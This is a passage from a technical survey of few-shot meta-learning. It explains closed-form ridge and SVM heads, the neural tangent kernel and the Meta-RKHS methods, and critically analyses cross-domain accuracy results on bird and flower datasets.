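The last two expressions give the same answer, but the first inverts an e by e matrix and the second an n by n matrix. The second needs far less computation here, because a 5-way 5-shot task has 25 support images (n), while a deep backbone can produce 16,000 features (e). Since the solution is a formula, the software can differentiate through it and train the backbone to produce features that suit ridge regression. The outer loop also learns the penalty λ, along with a scale and an offset that turn the regression outputs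 into usable class scores. *E2MPL*, a 2024 method for few-shot learning across visual domains, uses the same solution, also with a learnable penalty.

Lee, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization*, a different team from the one behind *Learning to Balance*, built a method called MetaOptNet that accepts either ridge regression or a support vector machine (SVM) as its head, the part that classifies the features. The SVM chooses one weight vector $w_k$ per class by solving

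$$\min_{\{w_k\},\,\xi}\; \tfrac12\sum_k \lVert w_k\rVert^2 + C\sum_n \xi_n \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_{y_n}\!\cdot f_\phi(x_n) - w_k\!\cdot f_\phi(x_n) \ge 1 - \delta_{y_n,k} - \xi_n .$$

Here $\delta_{y_n,k}$ is 1 when k is the correct class $y_n$ and 0 otherwise. Each support image should score at least 1 higher for its correct class than for any other class. The slack $\xi_n$ allows an image to miss that margin, and the constant C sets how heavily misses are penalized. Images that exceed the margin don't affect the weights, whereas in ridge regression every support image does.

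The SVM problem has no closed formula, but it is convex and has a single best solution, which a standard solver finds. As in iMAML, the method computes the outer gradient from the conditions that hold at the solution, so it does not need to store the solver's steps. Lee, Maji and colleagues also rewrote the problem so that it has one unknown per support image and class. With 16,000 features, this reduces a 5-way 5-shot task from 80,000 unknowns to 125. They ran the solver for three iterations because this gave slightly better accuracy than running it to convergence.

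Their comparison used the same 12-layer backbone for all three heads. The table gives accuracy on 5-way tasks from each benchmark's own test classes, with an uncertainty of 0.5 to 0.7 points.

| Head | CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | FC-100, 1-shot | FC-100, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages | 72.2 | 83.5 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Ridge regression | 72.6 | 84.3 | 40.5 | 55.3 |
| SVM | 72.0 | 84.2 | 41.1 | 55.5 |

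On CIFAR-FS the choice of head makes almost no difference. On FC-100, which has the same images but keeps related classes in the same split, the SVM scores 3.6 points higher than class averages in 1-shot tasks and 3.0 points higher in 5-shot tasks. Lee, Maji and colleagues suggest that a backbone's features cluster more tightly for training classes than for unfamiliar ones, so a more flexible head helps most when the test classes are least like the training classes.

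The experiment does not isolate that cause. The ridge and SVM heads were trained with 15 support images per class on FC-100 and 5 on CIFAR-FS, while the averaging head was trained with the same number as in the test. Since the SVM's accuracy generally rose with the number of support images per class in training, part of the FC-100 lead may come from this difference. With one image per class, the heads cannot spot erratic features in the support set, so their lead in 1-shot tasks must come from some other property of the heads or from the backbones they trained.

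The better head also depends on the size of the backbone. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, class averages beat the SVM by 70.68% to 68.76% with a four-layer network producing 1,600 features, but the SVM won by 78.63% to 75.60% with a 12-layer network producing 16,000. The ranking also varies with the type of test. Setlur and colleagues found class averages first, ridge second and the SVM third on shoe-classification tasks without distribution shift, and the reverse order on mini-ImageNet.

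### The neural tangent kernel

The ridge formula uses feature vectors only through their inner products, which measure similarity. For a query with feature vector $q$, the prediction is $(qX^\top)(XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}Y$, where $qX^\top$ contains the query's similarity to each support image and $XX^\top$ contains the similarities among the support images. Any other reasonable similarity measure, called a kernel, could replace the inner product.

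Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied a kernel that comes from training itself. It measures how much a gradient step on one image changes the network's output on another. Suppose the network has a single output $f_\theta(x)$ and takes one small step of size η on an image x′ with label y′, using squared error. The weights move by $\eta\,(y' - f_\theta(x'))\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')$. To a first approximation, the output on another image x then changes by

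$$\eta\,\big(y' - f_\theta(x')\big)\;\Theta(x, x'), \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x').$$

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. When Θ(x, x′) is large, correcting the output on x′ also changes the output on x strongly, and when it is zero, the output on x stays the same.

In the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the final linear layer contributes the same inner product of features that the ridge head uses, because the gradient with respect to that layer's weights is the feature vector. The earlier layers contribute the remaining terms, so a classifier built on the full kernel behaves as if the backbone could adapt too, though only to a first approximation.

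In an ordinary network, Θ changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that in a fully connected network, Θ approaches a fixed kernel as the layers become infinitely wide and stays constant during training. Training with squared error then becomes a linear problem with an exact solution. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes this approximation as good when the width is "sufficiently large" and mentions similar results for other architectures. Jacot and colleagues tested it by training networks with 500 and 10,000 units per layer for 200 steps, and found that the kernel grew noticeably in the narrower network but barely changed in the wider one. Zhou and colleagues mostly used a four-layer convolutional network with 32 filters per layer, which is far from the infinite-width limit.

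### Meta-RKHS-I: rewarding a steep start

Zhou and colleagues derived two methods from this kernel. Their names refer to the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that a kernel defines. Meta-RKHS-I removes the inner loop from training and replaces it with an extra term in the loss. One gradient step of size α lowers the loss by approximately α times the squared length of the gradient. MAML with one step therefore comes close to minimising

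$$\mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\mathcal{L}_T(\theta) - \alpha\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_T(\theta)\rVert^2\Big],$$

and Meta-RKHS-I minimises this expression directly. The first term asks for starting weights that already have a low loss on each task. The second rewards starting weights from which the loss falls steeply. With α = 0 only the first term remains, as in Reptile with a single inner step.

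They stated the objective in the function space and proved that the gradient has the same length there as in weight space. They also showed that, for a small enough step size α, replacing α by kα approximates k adaptation steps, with an error that shrinks as the network gets deeper. Training therefore needs no chain of inner steps. At test time, Meta-RKHS-I still adapts by gradient descent on the support set, so it keeps MAML's problem of fixed step sizes on a target dataset.

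The approximation needs a small step size α, as the parabola from the gradient-step example shows. With curvature a = 1 and an error of 1, the loss is 0.5. A real gradient step of size 0.8 would lower it to 0.02, but the approximation gives 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which is impossible for a squared error. Once α exceeds 1/(2a), the approximate objective falls as the starting weight moves further from the solution, so minimising it would push the weight in the wrong direction.

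On mini-ImageNet, Meta-RKHS-I scored about three percentage points higher than first-order MAML in both 1-shot and 5-shot tasks. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that it does better because it searches a smaller space of functions. That is hard to reconcile with their theorem, which shows that the objective in the function space equals one in the weights of the same network. A simpler explanation is that the gradient of the reward term contains second derivatives, which first-order MAML discards. In a separate comparison, Meta-RKHS-I was more accurate than Reptile at every number of test-time steps tried.

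### Meta-RKHS-II: solving for the adapted output

Meta-RKHS-II takes no gradient steps in the inner loop, even at test time. It treats adaptation as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and it assumes that the kernel stays constant while this happens. The amount of adaptation is then a time t, roughly the step size multiplied by the number of steps. Let X now stand for the support images themselves, Y for their labels, H(X, X) for the matrix of kernel values between support images, and H(x, X) for the row of kernel values between a query x and each support image. The adapted output is

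$$f^{\,t}(x) = f_\theta(x) + H(x,X)\,H(X,X)^{-1}\big(I - e^{-tH(X,X)}\big)\big(Y - f_\theta(X)\big).$$

The last factor contains the errors that the unadapted network makes on the support set. The factor before it determines how much of those errors the adaptation has corrected by time t, and the kernel values spread the correction to the query. As t goes to infinity the exponential disappears:

$$f^{\,\infty}(x) = f_\theta(x) + H(x,X)\,H(X,X)^{-1}\big(Y - f_\theta(X)\big).$$

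At that point the function fits every support label exactly, and its correction term is ridge regression with the NTK and a penalty of zero. The outer loop updates θ to reduce the formula's squared error on the query images. Inverting H(X, X) takes little compute because the matrix has only one row per support image.

For classification, Zhou and colleagues write the labels as numbers. In a 5-way task, an image has the value 0.8 for its correct class and −0.2 for each of the other four, and the method picks the class with the largest prediction. They copy the network's initial output across all the classes. Although they do not say so, the terms involving $f_\theta$ are then the same for every class and cancel when the method compares classes. The starting function therefore has no influence on which class the method picks, and the starting weights affect it only through the kernel.

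In the theory behind the method, the kernel of an infinitely wide network depends only on the depth, the type of nonlinearity and the variance of the random starting weights. Training never changes this kernel, so meta-training could not improve how the method classifies images. Meta-RKHS-II instead needs a network whose kernel hardly changes during one task but changes a great deal over thousands of tasks. The outer loop trains the formula itself, so the formula doesn't need to match what gradient descent would do in a 32-filter network. Making the network wider did not help much. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, the method scored 65.40% with 32 filters per layer, 66.97% with 100 and 65.21% with 200, each uncertain by about one point.

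The learned kernel does matter, however. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the NTK with a Gaussian kernel, a standard kernel in which similarity decreases with distance, 5-shot accuracy fell from 65.40% to 54.9% on mini-ImageNet and from 51.36% to 38.2% on FC-100.

Like the gradient methods, these rules carry some settings unchanged to a target dataset.

| Method | Learned on the source, then fixed | Chosen by hand, then fixed | Computed afresh from the target's support set |
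|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | backbone | type of distance | class averages |
| Ridge head (Bertinetto and colleagues) | backbone, penalty λ, scale, offset | nothing in the solver | linear weights |
| Ridge head (MetaOptNet) | backbone, scale | λ = 50 | linear weights |
| SVM head (MetaOptNet) | backbone, scale | C = 0.1; 3 solver iterations | linear weights |
| Meta-RKHS-I | starting weights | size and number of test-time steps | adapted weights |
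| Meta-RKHS-II | starting weights, which define the kernel | adaptation time t | kernel values, adapted output |

### A task with two support images

Suppose a task has one support image from each of two classes, with labels +1 and −1, and the kernel gives

$$H(X,X) = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H(x,X) = (0.6,\; 0.3), \qquad f_\theta = 0 .$$

Each support image has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.2 with the other. The query has a similarity of 0.6 with the first and 0.3 with the second.

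1. The initial output is 0, so the errors to correct are the labels themselves, (1, −1).
2. Multiplying the matrix by (1, −1) gives (0.8, −0.8). Its inverse therefore turns (1, −1) into (1.25, −1.25).
3. Weighting these by the query's similarities gives 0.6 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.375.

At infinite time the prediction is therefore 0.375, which is positive, so the method assigns the query to the first class. At adaptation time 1, the correction has reached $1 - e^{-0.8} = 0.55$ of its final size, and the prediction is about 0.21. At time 10, it has reached more than 99.9% of its final size. Ridge regression on the same kernel values would also give 0.21 with a penalty of about 0.65, so stopping early and penalising large weights have similar effects.

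If the query is equally similar to both support images, say 0.45 to each, the two contributions cancel and the prediction is 0 at every adaptation time, which favors neither class. This could happen on CUB if a kernel trained on FC-100 objects responded to the shape of a bird but not to the markings that distinguish two species. A better solver can't fix this, because the kernel values don't contain the information needed to separate the classes.

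Two support images that are almost identical under the kernel can be a worse case than two that are exactly identical. Suppose they have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and the query has similarities of 0.96 and 0.94 to them. The inverse matrix turns (1, −1) into (20, −20), so a difference of 0.02 in similarity becomes a prediction of 0.4 at infinite time. This is larger than the 0.375 above, even though the evidence is much weaker. At time 10 the prediction is 0.16. In both of these tasks each support image has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the adaptation time changes only the size of the prediction, not its sign. If the two self-similarities differed, or if there were more support images, the adaptation time would also change the images' relative influence and could change the chosen class.

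### How long to adapt

Jacot and colleagues explain why stopping early can help. The errors on the support set can be split into principal components. By time t, the error along each component has been multiplied by $e^{-\lambda t}$, where λ is the component's eigenvalue, a measure of how strongly the kernel responds to it. At t = 10, adaptation has corrected over 99.9% of the error along a component with λ = 0.8, 39% with λ = 0.05 and 5% with λ = 0.005. Components with small eigenvalues are typically noisier, so stopping early leaves most of the noise unfitted.

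The eigenvalue takes the place of the curvature a from the parabola, which allows a direct comparison with gradient steps. Five steps of size 0.8 correspond to a time of 4. The table gives the remaining error in each case, from a starting error of 1.

| Rule | Source task, a = 1 | Flatter target task, a = 0.25 | Steeper target task, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five gradient steps of size 0.8 | 0.0003 | 0.328 | −5.38 |
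| Gradient flow to t = 4 | 0.018 | 0.368 | 0.000006 |

Gradient flow cannot overshoot, so the steep task no longer diverges. The flat task is still under-adapted at a fixed time. Only the infinite-time formula solves this, but it also fits the noise.

Zhou and colleagues tested five adaptation times on the two benchmarks' own test classes. The uncertainty is a little over two points for 1-shot accuracies and about one point for 5-shot accuracies.

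| Adaptation time | mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | FC-100, 1-shot | FC-100, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.67 | 64.51 | 36.50 | 48.35 |
| 1 | 48.27 | 64.28 | 38.80 | 49.79 |
| 10 | 50.53 | 65.40 | 41.20 | 51.36 |
| 100 | 49.13 | 64.24 | 38.80 | 48.59 |
| infinite | 48.70 | 64.95 | 37.60 | 49.48 |

Accuracy is highest at t = 10 in all four columns, and they conclude that adapting to the end overfits the few support images. The evidence is reasonable on FC-100, where t = 10 beats infinite time by 3.6 points in 1-shot tasks and 1.9 in 5-shot tasks. On mini-ImageNet the differences are within the uncertainty. Accuracy there is also higher at t = 0.1 than at t = 1 in both columns, which is inconsistent with a smooth rise to a peak at t = 10.

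Zhou and colleagues also report the t = 10 accuracies for Meta-RKHS-II in their main comparison with other methods. If they chose t = 10 by looking at these test results, that comparison is somewhat biased in the method's favor. On FC-100 1-shot tasks, the infinite-time version scores 37.60%, slightly below the 38.00% they report for MAML. They did not repeat the ablation on birds or flowers, where the kernel's eigenvalues, and therefore the best time, could be different.

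### Why the authors expected robustness

Meta-RKHS-II was the most accurate of the seven methods in Zhou and colleagues' bird and flower tests. It was also the most robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors. Zhou and colleagues give three reasons for expecting this, which they suggest work only in combination. They call the explanation intuitive and say existing theory is insufficient for a formal one.

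One reason to use the formula is that meta-training supplies a good starting point. Research has found that the kernel of a finite network changes chaotically early in training, and that a good initialisation can put the network in a state where the fixed-kernel approximation works. But the starting point is good for tasks from the source benchmark, and this doesn't explain why the kernel it defines should separate bird species.

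They also argue that the adapted model has a simpler decision boundary because it is linear, so fewer images lie close enough to the boundary for a small change to push them across. The model is linear in the network's weights, but its features are gradients that are highly nonlinear functions of the pixels, so its boundary between two kinds of image can still be complicated. The argument also concerns small changes to an image, whereas moving from FC-100 to CUB replaces the images altogether.

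The remaining reason is that the model works with many different adaptation times t, and that finite times are harder to attack than infinite time, partly because gradients through the finite-time formula are more complicated to compute. Only the first part matters for a new dataset, because a method that tolerates a poorly chosen t should lose less accuracy when the target needs a different one. The ablation supports this tolerance on mini-ImageNet, where a thousandfold change in t moves accuracy by at most 2.3 points. On FC-100 1-shot tasks, the same change lowers accuracy by up to 4.7 points, more than the 3.2 points by which Meta-RKHS-II leads MAML there.

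## The FC-100 experiment: seven methods tested on birds and flowers

Zhou and colleagues expected Meta-RKHS-II, which computes its adapted output from a kernel formula, to perform better on a new dataset than methods that take gradient steps. They trained it and six other methods on FC-100 or mini-ImageNet, then tested them on bird species from CUB and on VGG Flowers. Meta-RKHS-II came first in all eight comparisons. The ranking of the other six varied with the source benchmark, the target and the number of support images, and it varied most after training on FC-100.

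### How the test worked

The other six methods were MAML, first-order MAML, Reptile, iMAML, Bayesian TAML and Meta-RKHS-I. Each one trained a four-layer convolutional network with 32 filters per layer on the source benchmark. The network was then tested on tasks with five bird species or five kinds of flower and one or five support images per class. It adapted to each support set separately, without first training on the target dataset's other classes. The design follows Lee and colleagues, but with a fixed number of support images. The reported accuracies are averages over three independent runs.

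Zhou and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves on the birds and flowers, using another researcher's code for iMAML. They do not list these methods' inner step sizes or say how they chose them. Some baseline scores on the source benchmarks are not their own. The MAML and first-order MAML accuracies they report on mini-ImageNet match those in the 2017 MAML paper to the second decimal, so in these two rows the mini-ImageNet and bird scores probably come from different groups' networks.

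The paper also leaves out how the researchers fitted FC-100's 32-pixel images and the 84-pixel photographs of birds and flowers to the same network. In the standard version of this network, each of the four convolutional layers halves the width and height of its input, rounding down. An 84-pixel image shrinks to 42, 21, 10 and then 5 pixels across, which leaves 5 × 5 × 32 = 800 features for the final layer. A 32-pixel image ends up 2 pixels across and leaves 128. MAML and its relatives reuse the final layer from training, and a layer with 128 inputs cannot accept 800. The researchers must have enlarged the FC-100 images, shrunk the photographs after all, or changed the network.

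Enlarging the FC-100 images adds no detail, so the backbone would learn from blurred pictures and then be tested on sharp ones. Shrinking the test images would remove some of the fine markings that separate one bird species from another. Either could hurt some methods more than others, and the paper does not measure the effect. Training on mini-ImageNet avoids the problem because its images are already 84 by 84.

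The paper also omits three smaller details: whether the classes used to decide when to stop training came from the source or the target, which adaptation time Meta-RKHS-II used on the targets, and whether every method normalised a task's query images together, as the code of Lee and colleagues did. For Reptile, that last choice made a difference of about three points in accuracy on mini-ImageNet.

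### The accuracies

The first table shows results for methods trained on FC-100. The own-test columns show accuracy on FC-100's unseen classes, which Zhou and colleagues did not report for Bayesian TAML. All figures are percentages on 5-way tasks.

| Trained on FC-100 | Own test, 1-shot | CUB, 1-shot | VGG Flowers, 1-shot | Own test, 5-shot | CUB, 5-shot | VGG Flowers, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
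| MAML | 38.00 ± 1.95 | 31.58 ± 1.89 | 50.82 ± 1.94 | 49.34 ± 0.97 | 41.72 ± 1.29 | 65.19 ± 1.36 |
| First-order MAML | 37.73 ± 1.93 | 32.34 ± 1.57 | 49.90 ± 1.78 | 49.05 ± 0.99 | 41.96 ± 1.53 | 66.87 ± 1.45 |
| Reptile | 38.40 ± 1.94 | 33.56 ± 1.40 | 46.77 ± 1.81 | 50.50 ± 0.87 | 42.79 ± 1.38 | 67.97 ± 0.71 |
| iMAML | 38.38 ± 1.70 | 32.49 ± 1.52 | 49.96 ± 1.98 | 49.41 ± 0.80 | 38.92 ± 1.62 | 59.80 ± 1.82 |
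| Bayesian TAML | not reported | 31.82 ± 0.49 | 49.58 ± 0.55 | not reported | 43.97 ± 0.57 | 67.36 ± 0.53 |
| Meta-RKHS-I | 38.90 ± 1.90 | 34.12 ± 1.34 | 48.81 ± 1.89 | 51.47 ± 0.86 | 43.31 ± 1.43 | 69.02 ± 0.62 |
| Meta-RKHS-II | 41.20 ± 2.17 | 36.35 ± 1.07 | 59.75 ± 1.23 | 51.36 ± 0.96 | 49.92 ± 0.68 | 76.32 ± 0.58 |

The second table covers the same tests after training on mini-ImageNet.

| Trained on mini-ImageNet | Own test, 1-shot | CUB, 1-shot | VGG Flowers, 1-shot | Own test, 5-shot | CUB, 5-shot | VGG Flowers, 5-shot |
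|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 48.70 ± 1.84 | 34.23 ± 1.52 | 52.98 ± 1.76 | 63.11 ± 0.93 | 52.36 ± 0.94 | 67.52 ± 1.30 |
| First-order MAML | 48.07 ± 1.75 | 35.32 ± 1.69 | 53.86 ± 1.64 | 63.15 ± 0.91 | 52.02 ± 0.71 | 68.83 ± 1.16 |
| Reptile | 49.70 ± 1.83 | 35.61 ± 1.38 | 53.57 ± 1.58 | 65.91 ± 0.84 | 51.93 ± 0.89 | 71.62 ± 1.25 |
| iMAML | 49.30 ± 1.88 | 40.55 ± 0.61 | 54.97 ± 0.80 | 64.89 ± 0.95 | 46.31 ± 2.03 | 60.67 ± 1.91 |
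| Bayesian TAML | not reported | 41.57 ± 0.60 | 58.56 ± 0.66 | not reported | 61.78 ± 0.56 | 77.95 ± 0.46 |
| Meta-RKHS-I | 51.10 ± 1.82 | 36.73 ± 1.26 | 54.79 ± 1.61 | 66.19 ± 0.80 | 54.19 ± 0.73 | 72.76 ± 1.08 |
| Meta-RKHS-II | 50.53 ± 2.09 | 45.36 ± 0.87 | 60.80 ± 1.02 | 65.40 ± 0.91 | 65.21 ± 0.64 | 78.25 ± 0.49 |

Every method did worse on both birds and flowers after training on FC-100 than after training on mini-ImageNet. The drop was largest on 5-shot bird tasks, at 7 to 18 points. On 5-shot flower tasks, six of the seven methods dropped by less than 4 points.

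### Flowers are easier than FC-100's own test, and birds are harder

After training on FC-100, MAML had a 1-shot accuracy of 38.00% on FC-100's own test classes, 50.82% on flowers and 31.58% on birds, compared with 20% for guessing. All six methods with a score on FC-100's test classes did best on flowers and worst on birds at both shot numbers. On 1-shot tasks, they scored 8 to 19 points higher on flowers than on FC-100 and 5 to 6 points lower on birds.

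The FC-100 results don't show that moving to flowers does no harm, because FC-100's own test is hard by design. *BOIL* (2020), which introduces a variant of MAML under the same name, reports results for MAML trained on CIFAR-FS, which has the same images as FC-100 but a random split and an easier test. MAML scored 56.55% on CIFAR-FS's own test classes and 49.69% on VGG Flowers. That flower accuracy is only about a point away from the one after training on FC-100, but flowers look hard compared with CIFAR-FS's test and easy compared with FC-100's.

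A better comparison is with a network trained on the target dataset's own training classes. In *BOIL*, MAML trained on flowers reached 60.94% on 1-shot flower tasks, about ten points more than the 50.82% of the FC-100 network. The gap was also about ten points on 5-shot tasks. For birds, Park and Kang (2024), in *Fast Adaptation with Kernel and Gradient based Meta Learning*, trained MAML on CUB and got 54.47% on 1-shot tasks and 63.30% on 5-shot tasks, 22 to 23 points more than the FC-100 network of Zhou and colleagues. These gaps are approximate because the results come from different laboratories, and the BOIL networks had 64 filters and worked on 32-pixel images. Still, training on FC-100 instead of the target dataset seems to lower MAML's accuracy about twice as much on birds as on flowers.

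### Reptile and MAML trade places

On 1-shot tasks after FC-100 training, Reptile scored 1.98 points higher than MAML on birds and 4.05 points lower on flowers. The bird difference is about as large as the uncertainty in each score, and the flower difference is about twice the uncertainty. Of the seven methods, MAML ranked last on birds and second on flowers, while Reptile ranked third on birds and last on flowers.

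The table shows this gap in all four conditions, along with the gap between the two kernel methods. A positive number means the first-named method scored higher.

| Source and shots | Reptile minus MAML: own test | CUB | VGG Flowers | Meta-RKHS-II minus Meta-RKHS-I: own test | CUB | VGG Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-100, 1-shot | +0.40 | +1.98 | −4.05 | +2.30 | +2.23 | +10.94 |
| FC-100, 5-shot | +1.16 | +1.07 | +2.78 | −0.11 | +6.61 | +7.30 |
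| mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | +1.00 | +1.38 | +0.59 | −0.57 | +8.63 | +6.01 |
| mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | +2.80 | −0.43 | +4.10 | −0.79 | +11.02 | +5.49 |

After FC-100 training, the reversal between Reptile and MAML disappears with five images per class, and Reptile leads on both birds and flowers. After mini-ImageNet training on 5-shot tasks, a weaker reversal appears in the opposite direction, with Reptile well ahead on flowers and slightly behind on birds. These results do not support a simple rule that Reptile suits birds and MAML suits flowers.

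Kendall's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of methods that rank in the same order on both targets, minus the number that rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Meta-RKHS-II came first everywhere, so including it would only pull the result towards agreement. Leaving it out gives six methods and 15 pairs.

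After FC-100 training, the bird and flower rankings of the six methods agree on 4 pairs of methods and disagree on 11 in 1-shot tasks, a correlation of (4 − 11)/15 = −0.47. In 5-shot tasks, they agree on 13 pairs and disagree on 2, a correlation of +0.73. MAML accounts for much of the negative 1-shot correlation. It ranked last on birds and first on flowers, so the two rankings disagree on every pair that includes it. Without MAML, the 1-shot correlation is −0.20.

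If Bayesian TAML is also left out, the ranking of the remaining five methods on FC-100's own test set can be compared in the same way with their rankings on the bird and flower datasets.

| Source and shots | CUB and VGG Flowers (six methods) | Own test and CUB (five methods) | Own test and VGG Flowers (five methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-100, 1-shot | −0.47 | +0.80 | −0.40 |
| FC-100, 5-shot | +0.73 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
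| mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | +0.87 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | +0.60 | 0.00 | +0.60 |

The rankings oppose each other only in the FC-100 1-shot condition. Of these five methods, Meta-RKHS-I had the highest 1-shot accuracy on FC-100 and on birds, but it ranked fourth on flowers. The five FC-100 scores are within 1.2 points of each other, however, so their ranking is uncertain.

### The lead of Meta-RKHS-II

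After FC-100 training, Meta-RKHS-II did best on 1-shot tasks, beating second-place Meta-RKHS-I by 2.23 points on birds and second-place MAML by 8.93 points on flowers. On 5-shot tasks, it led by 5.95 points on birds and 7.30 points on flowers. On 1-shot flower tasks, Meta-RKHS-II scored only 1.05 points lower when trained on FC-100 instead of mini-ImageNet, while the other methods scored between 2 and 9 points lower.

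A comparison limited to the source benchmarks would have missed nearly all of Meta-RKHS-II's advantage. On 5-shot FC-100 tasks, the two kernel methods are practically tied, at 51.36% for Meta-RKHS-II and 51.47% for Meta-RKHS-I, but Meta-RKHS-II leads by about 7 points when the same networks are tested on birds and flowers. After training on mini-ImageNet, it is slightly behind Meta-RKHS-I on mini-ImageNet's own test at both shot numbers, but 5 to 11 points ahead on the target datasets.

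Zhou and colleagues conclude that both of their methods generalise better to other datasets. Their results support this well for Meta-RKHS-II, but are mixed for Meta-RKHS-I. After mini-ImageNet training, Bayesian TAML beat Meta-RKHS-I in all four comparisons, by 4 to 8 points. After FC-100 training, Meta-RKHS-I came second on 1-shot birds and 5-shot flowers, third on 5-shot birds and sixth on 1-shot flowers.

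The size of Meta-RKHS-II's lead over Bayesian TAML also depends on the training dataset. After mini-ImageNet training, the lead was larger on birds (3.79 points on 1-shot tasks and 3.43 on 5-shot tasks) than on flowers (2.24 and 0.30). After FC-100 training, it was larger on flowers.

### Bayesian TAML and iMAML

Bayesian TAML, which uses a trained encoder to adjust its adaptation to the support set, changed rank the most when the training dataset changed. After training on mini-ImageNet, it came second in all four comparisons, with 41.57% accuracy on 1-shot bird tasks. After training on FC-100, its accuracy on those tasks was 31.82%, second from last and 0.24 points above MAML. On 1-shot flower tasks it was 1.24 points below MAML. It ranked higher on 5-shot tasks, coming second on birds and fourth on flowers. In all four comparisons, its accuracy was 9 to 18 points lower after training on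 FC-100 than on mini-ImageNet, a larger drop than for any other method.

One possible explanation is that the encoder learned adjustments that suit mini-ImageNet-like tasks but learned no useful ones from FC-100. Another is that the method trained badly on FC-100 with the settings used. Lee and colleagues had not set up their code for FC-100. The method's accuracy on FC-100's own test set would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper does not report it.

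Bayesian TAML is unlikely to have a general weakness with small CIFAR images, since it also beat MAML when Lee and colleagues trained on CIFAR-FS and tested on photographed digits. The fixed number of support images isn't an obvious cause either, although it means that only one of the method's balancing terms, z, is useful. In their tests, a version with z alone still beat MAML by 3.3 points on birds, and Bayesian TAML comfortably beat MAML in the fixed-number tests after mini-ImageNet training.

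iMAML's rank depends on the number of support images. After mini-ImageNet training, it came third on both targets with one image per class and last on both with five. Going from one image to five raised its bird accuracy by 5.76 points, compared with 18.13 for MAML. The same change raised iMAML's accuracy on mini-ImageNet's own test classes by 15.59 points, so it is not generally bad at using more images. The penalty that pulls iMAML's weights back towards their starting values may explain this pattern. On an unfamiliar dataset, it could help when one image per class gives little reliable information, and hurt when five images give enough to justify a larger change. No experiment in the paper varies the penalty, and a problem in the borrowed code could produce the same pattern.

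### What other groups measured

No other group appears to have published the FC-100 test on birds and flowers. The closest match is the CIFAR-FS experiment in *BOIL*, where MAML reached 49.69% accuracy on VGG Flowers with one image and 64.49% with five. Zhou and colleagues got 50.82% and 65.19% after training on FC-100. The similar results give some support to their MAML baseline on flowers, but the two experiments differ in source split, image size and number of filters, and the effects of those differences could partly cancel out.

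The variant that paper is named after updates only the backbone in the inner loop, not the final layer. It beat MAML by 1.48 points on CIFAR-FS's own 1-shot tasks, 7.08 on flowers and 2.26 on aircraft, another fine-grained dataset. Similarly, Meta-RKHS-II trained on FC-100 beat MAML by 3.20 points on FC-100's own test, 8.93 on flowers and 4.77 on birds. The wider lead on flowers is therefore not limited to kernel methods or to one laboratory's code.

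Several groups have measured individual baselines in nominally the same setting. *Meta-Learning with Adaptive Hyperparameters* (2020) includes MAML in its bird tests, and *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation* (2023) includes first-order MAML. The networks in both papers had four layers and were trained on mini-ImageNet.

| Test | Zhou and colleagues | Other measurements |
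|---|---|---|
| MAML, FC-100 own test, 1-shot | 38.00 | 35.86 in Park and Kang; 35.99 in *BOIL* |
| MAML, FC-100 own test, 5-shot | 49.34 | 43.48 in Park and Kang; 47.58 in *BOIL* |
| MAML, mini-ImageNet to CUB, 1-shot | 34.23 | 37.62 in Park and Kang |
| MAML, mini-ImageNet to CUB, 5-shot | 52.36 | 51.91 in Park and Kang; 52.70 in *Meta-Learning with Adaptive Hyperparameters* |
| First-order MAML, mini-ImageNet to CUB, 1-shot | 35.32 | 36.26 in *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation* |

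The 5-shot bird figures agree to within half a point, and the 1-shot figures differ by 1 to 3 points. On FC-100's own test, Zhou and colleagues' MAML baseline scores 2 to 6 points higher than the others, so they evidently did not handicap MAML there. But a 6-point spread for one method on one benchmark is larger than most of the differences among the six methods that scored below Meta-RKHS-II.

Park and Kang's bird test appears to have used mini-ImageNet as the general dataset, so it does not repeat the FC-100 experiment. They name FC-100 when describing the set-up, but mini-ImageNet in their results table and discussion. The scores fit mini-ImageNet better, since as FC-100 results their MAML scores would be 6 and 10 points above those of Zhou and colleagues.

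Their own method also adapts by a kernel formula, using a Gaussian kernel, and adds a gradient term like the one in Meta-RKHS-I. It beat MAML on birds by 1.03 points with one image per class and by 3.01 with five. Meta-RKHS-II beat MAML by 11.13 and 12.85 points in the same tests. Solving for the adapted output evidently isn't enough by itself to produce a large lead, and the choice of kernel may matter more.

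No independent measurement of Meta-RKHS-II seems to exist. *Meta-Learning with Task-Adaptive Loss Function for Few-Shot Learning* (2021) lists FC-100 results for both kernel methods, but the accuracies and uncertainties are identical to the original paper's, so they are almost certainly taken from there. In *Meta-Learning with Adaptive Hyperparameters*, the best accuracy on 5-shot bird tasks after mini-ImageNet training was 61.82%, from a version of MAML with two changes to how it adapts. That is 9 points above plain MAML and about the same as Bayesian TAML's 61.78%, but 3.4 points below Meta-RKHS-II.

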